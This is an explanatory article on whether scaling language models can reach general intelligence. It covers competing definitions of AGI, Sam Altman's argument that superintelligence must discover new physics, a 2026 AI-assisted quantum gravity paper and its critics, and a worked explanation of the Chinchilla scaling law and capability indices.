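# Whether scaling language models can reach general intelligence, and what discovering new physics would require

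## Language models, general intelligence and the question of scale

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes how likely each possible continuation is. By picking a likely continuation and repeating the step, it can write an answer, a program or a proof. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their makers have improved them largely by scaling, which means using more parameters, data and computation with the same method. Some researchers expect scaling to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Others expect it to fall short. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, sided with them in November 2023, when he also said that a superintelligence would have to be able to discover new physics.

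As of December 2026, the best public systems are very strong but uneven. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out unaided. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on it of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 98% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. AI systems have also settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored only 41% on a test of automating multi-step office workflows, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

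### From text prediction to a working system

Before a language model processes a text, other software splits the text into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model then outputs a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. After "The apple fell from the", for example, "tree" should get a high probability and "piano" a low one. The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on Transformer, a site that covers AI, likens parameters to knobs and puts their number in the hundreds of billions.

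Pretraining sets those parameters. The developer has the model guess each next token in a huge body of text, including much of the internet and a great many books. After each batch of guesses, the training program changes the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of computer code, because all of these help it guess. Nobody programs them in by hand. Training takes a huge amount of hardware. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, to train Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

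After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions or solve problems, so developers add reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The verifier may be a program that runs the model's code, a proof checker, an experiment, or a human or machine judge. Reinforcement learning trains the model to succeed at the task, possibly in a way that nobody has written down, rather than to predict what a person wrote next, as in pretraining. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model act as people intend).

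More gains come after training has ended. A model can spend extra computation on a single answer, usually by writing out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it commits itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 17.5% at the low setting, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum. (With reasoning switched off Astra scored 35.2%, better than at the low setting, so more thinking does not always help.)

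The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, matters at least as much here. Those scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. When ARC Prize switched to a harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, Astra's best score rose to 99.9% with the same parameters.

A harness can also supply tools, such as web search or a place to run code. In one trial with a code sandbox, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added a program for the combat rules and another to model the moving patrols. A model that pursues a goal like this over many steps, acting and then checking the result, is called an agent. Developers can run many agents as a team. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats such teams as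 one possible route past human-level AI, partly because software, unlike a person, can be copied perfectly, including everything it has in memory.

None of these additions changes the model's parameters, which normally stay fixed after release. Without looking things up, the model has no information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. It can search for yesterday's news and use what it finds, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world" in a speech covered by Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). He wants continual learning, which would make lasting updates to a system's knowledge while people are using it.

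### What counts as general intelligence

When OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, said Huang was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Whether Brockman and Huang were right depends largely on how AGI is defined.

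OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must be good at many kinds of work and do it without a person directing each step. Benchmarks of office tasks are directly relevant, but they do not settle whether a system meets this definition, because nobody knows how to convert a share of test questions into a share of the economy's work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also used a looser definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", which Johnson criticised for not specifying which humans, or what the systems must be smarter at.

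Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that an AGI must be able to do everything a human mind can do. That includes the highest creative achievements, such as devising a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or founding a new genre of art. It also includes physical skill. No single person could meet this standard, and Kantrowitz suggested that such a machine would be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed because individual people have, on rare occasions, produced new theories, so the human brain is evidently capable of it. In January 2026 he estimated that AGI was five to ten years away. Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that later that year he shortened his estimate to two or three years.

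In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new tasks. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. They have the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

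Astra's result under this definition is interesting because the definition is the hardest to satisfy by adding training data. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the ARC-AGI-3 games and counted their moves. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It still declined to call Astra an AGI because the games, unlike most of the world outside them, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at those puzzles. It finds the opposite fault in definitions based on performance, which can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially.

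Superintelligence is the level beyond AGI, a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues put the two levels unusually far apart. By their definitions, an AGI performs like the median person on most cognitive tasks, while a superintelligence outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists spending ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system as good as a competent professional in every field would fall between the two levels.

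Discovering new physics ranks differently on each of these scales. Altman treated it in 2023 as a mark of superintelligence, while Hassabis considers it a minimum requirement for AGI. In the terms that Genewein and colleagues use, an AGI need not be capable of it, since the median person has never discovered a law of nature and is unlikely to.

### Three questions in one

The argument over whether "scaling is enough" has a similar problem. People conduct it as though it were about one thing, and it is about at least three:

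1. Is pretraining alone enough? A developer would build a larger model, feed it more text and stop there.
2. Is the whole present recipe enough? This means pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation when answering, tools and teams of agents, with developers enlarging every part.
3. Does AGI need some different method, either added to the language model or in place of it?

Someone can think that pretraining alone cannot reach general intelligence and still expect the present recipe to succeed. This position is common and easy to hold, because the leading developers' products all go well beyond pretraining. Someone who thinks AGI is possible but that the present recipe cannot reach it must expect some different method to be needed, though not any particular one. The recipe might also work in principle but cost more than anyone could afford. A different method would then be necessary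 in practice, and both the recipe's supporters and its critics could claim to have been right.

The question about pretraining is easily confused with the one about the recipe, as when R&D World set Marcus's and Brockman's views side by side in 2026, some months before Astra. Marcus was answering the question about pretraining. He called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and said that the whole hypothesis behind them is that the mind works in one way, by "doing sequence prediction" over large amounts of data. Brockman considered OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, but he was talking about the recipe, not sequence prediction by itself. He said that better pretraining "makes all the other steps much easier", because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes when it tries out ideas and learns from its errors. A listener could accept both that prediction is only one of the things a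 mind does and that OpenAI was most of the way to AGI.

Brockman and Marcus also defined AGI differently. Brockman meant a system that could handle almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, though its abilities would still be "jagged". Marcus favours a much more demanding list of achievements, and doubts that AGI is the right goal for now.

Marcus and Brockman still disagree about whether the recipe can succeed, and evidence can bear on that question. Marcus also argues that these systems often fail on tasks that differ from those in their training, and if that is true of pretraining, it may well be true of reinforcement learning. He proposes a modular system that combines different kinds of methods, while Brockman is betting on a single model that does nearly everything.

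Hassabis and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, both doubt that scaling alone will produce general intelligence, but they disagree about the role of today's large models. LeCun has said that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), as Transformer reported. Hassabis, if pushed, also expects to need one or two more big breakthroughs, with continual learning, better memory and long-term planning high on the list. But he is sure that large models of today's kind will be a key component of the final system, and for him the only debate is whether they are "a key component or the only component". LeCun thinks the approach is a dead end and has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions.

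The line between scaling existing methods and adding a new one is blurry. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling up, as he uses the phrase, "also involves innovation", and the harness that lifted Astra's score by 37 points could count as either. Continual learning will be harder to classify. If a developer adds it to a large language model next year and the result is plainly an AGI, defenders of scaling could call continual learning another improvement to existing methods, while sceptics could call it the missing method.

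## Altman's argument that superintelligence must discover new physics

Altman spoke about such a missing method in November 2023 at the Cambridge Union, a debating society, where he accepted the Hawking Fellowship on behalf of the OpenAI team. GPT-4 was then the company's flagship model. A student asked him whether scaling language models further would lead to AGI.

According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*, Altman first defended scaling, saying that developers could and should push language models a lot further and that the peak of the hill they were climbing was "still pretty far away". But he also thought that "we need another breakthrough". He allowed that everything else might emerge if someone pushed extremely far, although "within reason" he did not expect scaling to produce something he considered critical to a general intelligence. For example, he would not call a system superintelligent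 if it could not discover novel physics. He said that training a model on what people already know, and teaching it to "clone the behavior of humans and human text", would not give it that ability. He said that what developers must add to a language model so that it can discover new physics was an old question in the field, and that answering it would be OpenAI's next quest.

Two critics of language models soon paraphrased Altman's answer. Marcus's version was "Deep learning is hitting a wall", but Altman had said nothing against deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers and covers far more than language models. LeCun, then at Meta, paraphrased Altman as saying that scaling "auto-regressive" models, which write one token after another, was giving diminishing returns. LeCun still saw deep learning as the foundation, but with different architectures and training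 goals. His paraphrase was closer to what Altman said but still not quite right, because Altman expected plenty more progress from scaling and only doubted that it would lead to new physics.

### The argument step by step

It is a little unfair to hold a spoken answer to the standards of a proof, but written out, the argument is short:

1. A system that cannot discover new physics is not a superintelligence.
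2. Training a model to copy human text will not, at any reasonable scale, produce a system that can discover new physics.
3. So this training will not, at any reasonable scale, produce a superintelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is about superintelligence, and the student had asked about AGI. To apply the argument to AGI, Altman would need to add that a general intelligence must also be able to discover new physics. Hassabis would agree with that. OpenAI's charter does not require it, because the charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and physics research is a tiny part of that work. Most people have never discovered any physics, and nobody thinks they lack general intelligence for that reason.

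The requirement is much more reasonable for superintelligence. Some people have discovered new physics, so a system that outdoes the best humans should, almost by definition, be able to do so too.

The claim about copying human text is harder to assess. The text a model trains on does not contain new physics, but it may contain the ingredients of a discovery, and Altman gave no reason why a very good imitator of physicists could not combine them. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind in mathematics, where an internal OpenAI model combined techniques from two different fields to disprove a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. That model presumably had a good deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining, so its success does not show what copying alone can achieve.

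Altman's argument is also only about copying, so even if it is sound, it leaves open whether the whole current training recipe could discover new physics. His prediction is hard to refute because it includes the words "within reason". If a model a million times larger than GPT-4 found a new law of nature by text prediction alone, he could fairly reply that the scale was not reasonable.

Altman made the ability to discover new physics a necessary condition for superintelligence, but he did not say it was sufficient, so a system that passes this test may still fall short in other ways. For example, a program that only fits formulas to measurements might find a new law but be unable to summarise a news story.

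### What counts as new physics

Programs of that sort exist, and whether they have already passed Altman's test depends on what he meant by "novel physics". Shalyt, Regev and their two co-authors, who work at the Technion in Israel and at MIT, sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

| Kind of discovery | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| New solution (a prediction, device or application) | The transistor | Weather prediction by neural networks |
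| New equation (a formula or law) | Kepler's laws of planetary motion | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| New framework (a set of principles or a mathematical language) | Calculus | None |

The dark matter formula came from symbolic regression, in which a program searches through possible formulas for one that fits the data. The formula uses the distribution of mass in nearby cosmic structures to predict how concentrated dark matter is. Like this formula, Kepler's laws fitted the observations without a deeper principle to explain them. Newton supplied the principles and mathematics from which physicists could deduce specific laws.

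Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between the categories are blurred. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a new framework. The Schwarzschild metric is technically just one solution of its equations, but it revealed black holes, and physicists trying to get beyond general relativity still work on the puzzles black holes raise.

If a new solution is enough, AI systems have passed Altman's test, but the test is nearly useless because a weather model can pass it. If he meant a new equation, AI systems have passed that test too, including some language models. Shalyt and colleagues count several formulas that language models found for scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each outcome of a particle collision, among the AI discoveries of this kind. On this reading, Altman's claim that something had to be added to text prediction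 is correct only if those models could not have found the formulas without their reinforcement learning.

If Altman meant a new framework, no AI system had met his standard by July 2026, when Shalyt and colleagues published their review. They attribute this mainly to a lack of judgement about which questions and principles are worth pursuing. The standard is very demanding, since even lesser kinds of discovery have won Nobel Prizes. The inventors of the transistor won one for what the review classes as a new solution, and Peter Higgs won one for a new equation. Altman did not specify a kind in Cambridge, but his later example, quantum gravity, suggests he meant a new framework.

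Whether a discovery needs experimental confirmation matters as much as what kind of discovery it is. A theoretical physicist argues in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) that nobody can prove a physical theory the way mathematicians prove a theorem, because it has to agree with observation. General relativity gave the right figure for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, with nothing adjusted to make it fit, but astronomers had known about that anomaly for decades. The theory also predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggested, which Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues checked during the 1919 eclipse.

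If only confirmed theories count as discoveries, Einstein did not discover general relativity until 1919, four years after he completed it. A machine with an equally good theory would also have to wait for data from a telescope or an accelerator, possibly for decades. That seems wrong for a test of intelligence, because confirmation would not make the machine any more intelligent. But if confirmation is not required, the bar may be too low. Physicists already have string theory and loop quantum gravity, two sophisticated mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity, and lack the evidence to choose between them or reject both. An AI system could add another. Science 2.0 suggests an intermediate standard for what a responsible announcement may claim: the new theory agrees with known physics and observations, and it makes predictions that experiments could test. That standard would also be sensible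 for Altman's purpose, since he asked what a system is able to discover.

### Altman's later statements

Altman sounded much more confident about AGI fourteen months after Cambridge. In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He said the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, for superintelligence, which he expected to speed up scientific discovery massively. He mentioned a new paradigm of models capable of complex reasoning but did not identify the breakthrough he had called for in 2023. If he meant the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, which TIME quoted alongside his claim, he could be confident about AGI and still not know how to build a machine that discovers physics.

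He remained optimistic during 2025. In February he said that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view" (Barfield 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). In August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Tech Trenches, *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*). In a late September interview, he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

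Altman returned to physics that same week, on 24 September, when he was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. According to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, the publisher's head, Mathias Döpfner, asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity* by the physicist David Deutsch, then surprised him by bringing Deutsch into the conversation live from Oxford. Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, has long argued that brute-force training cannot produce a real mind.

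Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that in a few years GPT-8 "figured out quantum gravity", a theory that reconciles general relativity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on this one (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*). He asked whether that would convince Deutsch, even if the model's output still looked like any other language model's. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes" (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*).

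In Cambridge in 2023, Altman had said that the ability to discover physics was necessary for superintelligence. Now he was asking whether discovering physics, and being able to explain how it was done, would be sufficient for a system to count as an AGI. Windows Central objected that a model might solve quantum gravity without being good at a wide range of other things, an objection that applies to the new test but not the old one.

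### Why the story matters to Deutsch

Deutsch answers that objection by appealing to people's stories. "How do we know that people are general intelligences? By telling their story," he wrote afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts*. In his view, human thinking is mainly choosing motivations, while turning a given motivation into actions, or a prompt into output, is mechanical. He similarly argues that scientists see a problem, guess at explanations, and then criticise and test the guesses, rather than extracting theories from data.

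Suppose two systems produce the same correct theory of quantum gravity. A physicist gave one the problem, the assumptions and a criterion for success, and it searched until it found a theory that met the criterion. The other noticed on its own that two accepted theories conflict, decided that this conflict mattered more than the other problems it could have worked on, and rejected several explanations before it found a good one. A test of the theory alone cannot distinguish the two systems. In Deutsch's view, only the second has done what makes people general intelligences, and there is no obvious reason why a system that can choose its own problems would be limited to physics.

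The story may not be true, because a language model can write a convincing account of its motives whether or not it matches what happened in the computation. Examiners would learn more from records of the run, including what people asked for and which ideas the system abandoned. Quantum gravity is also a poor choice of problem for this test. It is probably the most famous open question in fundamental physics, so a model that picks it may only be repeating what textbooks and articles say is important. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* reported that Hassabis has proposed a test with fewer hints, in which a system whose knowledge stops at 1911 must come up with general relativity.

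### From a new architecture to a quantum gravity paper

In about March 2026, Altman said in a talk that he would bet there is another architecture to find, one that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. (Transformers are the network design behind today's language models, and LSTMs are an older design they displaced.) He suggested using AI to help look for it. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treated this as a retreat from the January 2025 claim to know how to build AGI. That goes further than Altman's words, since he could believe that a much better architecture probably exists and still think the present one is good enough for AGI. Still, the remark fits badly with the idea that only scaling is left to do, and it is close to what he had said in Cambridge.

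OpenAI did not wait for such an architecture, or for new physics, before Brockman welcomed the AGI era at Astra's launch in September.

On 25 November 2026, something resembling the Berlin scenario seemed to happen. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI who is also affiliated with Stanford, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), which proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. He had worked on it with Astra for months, using about 400 million tokens. The theory starts from null cones, the surfaces that a pulse of light traces as it spreads from a point. Chandrasekaran reported a finite answer for a calculation about pairs of gravitons, the quanta of the gravitational field, where the traditional approach gives infinity. He also recovered the known relation between a black hole's entropy and its surface area.

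Altman shared the paper. In a post the next day, he praised Chandrasekaran's "correctly-placed confidence and courage", but he did not say in that post that quantum gravity was solved. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reproduces the post.

Chandrasekaran's paper does not solve quantum gravity. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, who works on a rival approach, argued in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that it does not come close. Its general strategy is to take a classical theory and turn its variables into quantum ones. The original version of that programme stalled in the 1980s. A quantum theory of gravity should reduce to general relativity at large scales. Chandrasekaran argues that his does, but the argument relies on a mathematical object, the Hamiltonian operator, that he never constructs. The theory must also keep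 the central symmetry of general relativity, which he assumes as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies his axioms. Oppenheim had a team of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against each. They found that, of 21 obstacles, the paper solves one minor one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim had not checked every detail of the agents' work, but his knowledge of the field made him confident of the overall verdict.

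Other reactions differed mainly in tone. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer complained that the paper contains no testable hypotheses, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat*. If so, it would fail even the intermediate standard, which does not require confirmation. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more impressed, saying that the same amount of work would have taken years before AI.

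Oppenheim expects more false alarms. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language made for that purpose, but physicists have no equivalent for checking a theory of nature. He wants physicists to agree in advance on tests that any proposed theory must pass.

Even a correct paper would not have met the condition that Altman put to Deutsch. Exame reported that Chandrasekaran described his way of working with AI at an OpenAI event in October. The scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while the agents develop calculations, try alternative approaches and review arguments. If he divided the work the same way here, the reasons for taking up this problem were his and not Astra's.

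## Next-token training and what larger scale buys

Altman's doubt in 2023 was about pretraining, in which the training software repeats one short procedure until the text or the budget runs out.

### One training step

The software feeds the model a passage from the training data and, at every position, calculates a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "tree" a probability of 50% after "The apple fell from the", and "tree" came next, the loss on that token is 0.69. At 5% it would be 3.0, and at 100% it would be zero. Researchers usually quote the average over many tokens. An average loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven.

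The software then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and completes the step by adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each token requires about two arithmetic operations per parameter on the way forward and four on the way back, so training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token.

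The loss doesn't measure truth. If a model continued a physics textbook from 1900 with a correct but undiscovered law, its loss would go up, because the textbook continues differently. This supports Altman's point about imitation, but it leaves open what else a model may learn as it gets better at prediction.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. They trained more than 400 models, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with over 16 billion, and fitted a formula to the results:

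L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/Dᵇ the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

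The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. The same arithmetic gives 0.163 for the data term, and adding E brings the loss to 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to 1.81.

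The larger run needs a hundred times the computation, because training computation grows with parameters multiplied by tokens. The typical probability of the right token rises from about one in seven to about one in six, and the loss above the floor E falls by half. Each further hundredfold increase in computation would halve this excess again.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which is proportional to the computation C raised to the power (a − b)/(a + b). If the exponents a and b are equal, that power is zero and the same ratio is best at every budget. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and training text in equal proportion, and trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. But their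 published exponents are not equal, and with their published constants the formula gives a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's size.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, explained the discrepancy. They recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. Part of the discrepancy came from rounding the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The rest came from the original fitting program, which averaged the errors instead of summing them and therefore stopped before it reached the best fit. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, which imply about 20 tokens per parameter after all.

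| Constants | Parameters and tokens | Floor E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Original | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Corrected | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Corrected | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.82 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

In both fits, a hundredfold increase in computation removes about half of the avoidable loss, but the fits give different estimates of how much loss is avoidable. The original constants give the larger model a loss slightly below the corrected estimate of a perfect predictor's loss. It would therefore be unwise to use either fit to estimate how close a much larger model would come to perfect prediction.

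### From loss to ability

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 may matter, though it is small. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. With the original constants, its predicted loss is about 1.99. Chinchilla took the same amount of computation to train, but had a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much training text. Its predicted loss is only 0.05 lower, yet it scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects.

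One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, and the model learns to give the right answer a probability of 90% instead of 1%. It has become competent at arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0045. Better guesses about names, punctuation and the phrasing of product reviews could lower the loss by thirty times as much without improving the model's arithmetic.

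Long tasks magnify small differences further. If a derivation takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes without an error in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. (This assumes that it cannot notice and repair its mistakes, which current models often can.)

Some test scores also climb from near zero to near perfect over a narrow range of ability, while others rise gradually over a wide one. FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, has turned out to be the first kind. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's models went from under 10% in early 2026 to 88% with Claude Fable 5.

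A developer can use a scaling law to forecast a model's loss before building it, which is very useful when deciding how to spend a hundred million dollars. Forecasting AGI would also require knowing the loss at which AGI appears, if there is one. No experiment has established that, and definitions of AGI differ too much for there to be a single answer.

### Text, money and electricity

The formula puts no upper limit on N and D, but both are limited in practice. Starting from the example's 14 trillion tokens, a tenfold increase in D requires 140 trillion tokens, and a second requires 1,400 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text. Fresh human text alone would therefore be enough for the first increase but not the second.

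Repeating text helps only partly. Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times, but Hoffmann and colleagues found consistent scaling results across datasets only for training that passes over the text once. Better text can make up for some of the shortage. One study that Besiroglu and colleagues cite found that a model needs fewer tokens per parameter when the data is higher quality.

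Developers can also have models write the training text. This can produce any number of tokens, but a model learns nothing from imitating its own output unless something selects or corrects that output first. In programming and mathematics, a verifier can discard every program that fails its tests and every proof with a gap. Useful synthetic text about new physics is much harder to produce because physics has no such verifier.

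Computation is the other constraint. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with ten trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens and 1.75 × 10²⁸ operations. A hundred thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take five and a half years to train it. At a kilowatt per chip, a low estimate once cooling is included, they would draw 100 megawatts throughout, about as much as 80,000 American homes. Using more chips would shorten the run but increase the cost of buildings and power lines. Barfield wrote in March 2025 that the industry was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware and the energy to run it.

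### The slowdown reports of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg reported similar disappointment at several laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, and he later spoke of a return to an "age of research". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

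These reports are compatible with the scaling laws, because a developer can get the loss it predicted and still be disappointed in the product. By the original Chinchilla constants, ten times the computation removes only about 30% of the loss above the floor, and users may hardly notice the difference.

Progress then accelerated, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning rather than pretraining. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and developers moved a growing share of their effort into these methods. Pretraining also improved. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, who had worked on Chinchilla, credited better pretraining as well as better post-training, and said he saw no wall ahead. The people who reported a slowdown in pretraining may well have been right about the models they had seen, but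 anyone who inferred that AI as a whole was about to stall was wrong.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor way to follow progress over several years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by fitting an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that links a model's general capability to its expected score. Because the sets of benchmarks used for different models overlap, the fit can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they have no useful benchmark in common.

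ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026 with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it the following week. The record rose 13 points in about five months. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year.

Small differences on the index, such as a one-point lead, mean little. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4. The index also has no natural unit. A model that scores 170 is very probably better than one that scores 160, but nobody can say that the step from 160 to 170 is as large as the step from 150 to 160. The same analysis's main finding, that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two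 years as over the two before, depends on equal differences in score representing equal differences in capability.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the speed-up may be less general than it looks. Computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes these fields natural targets for reinforcement learning, and progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

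### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models at the time had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that figure had been doubling roughly every seven months.

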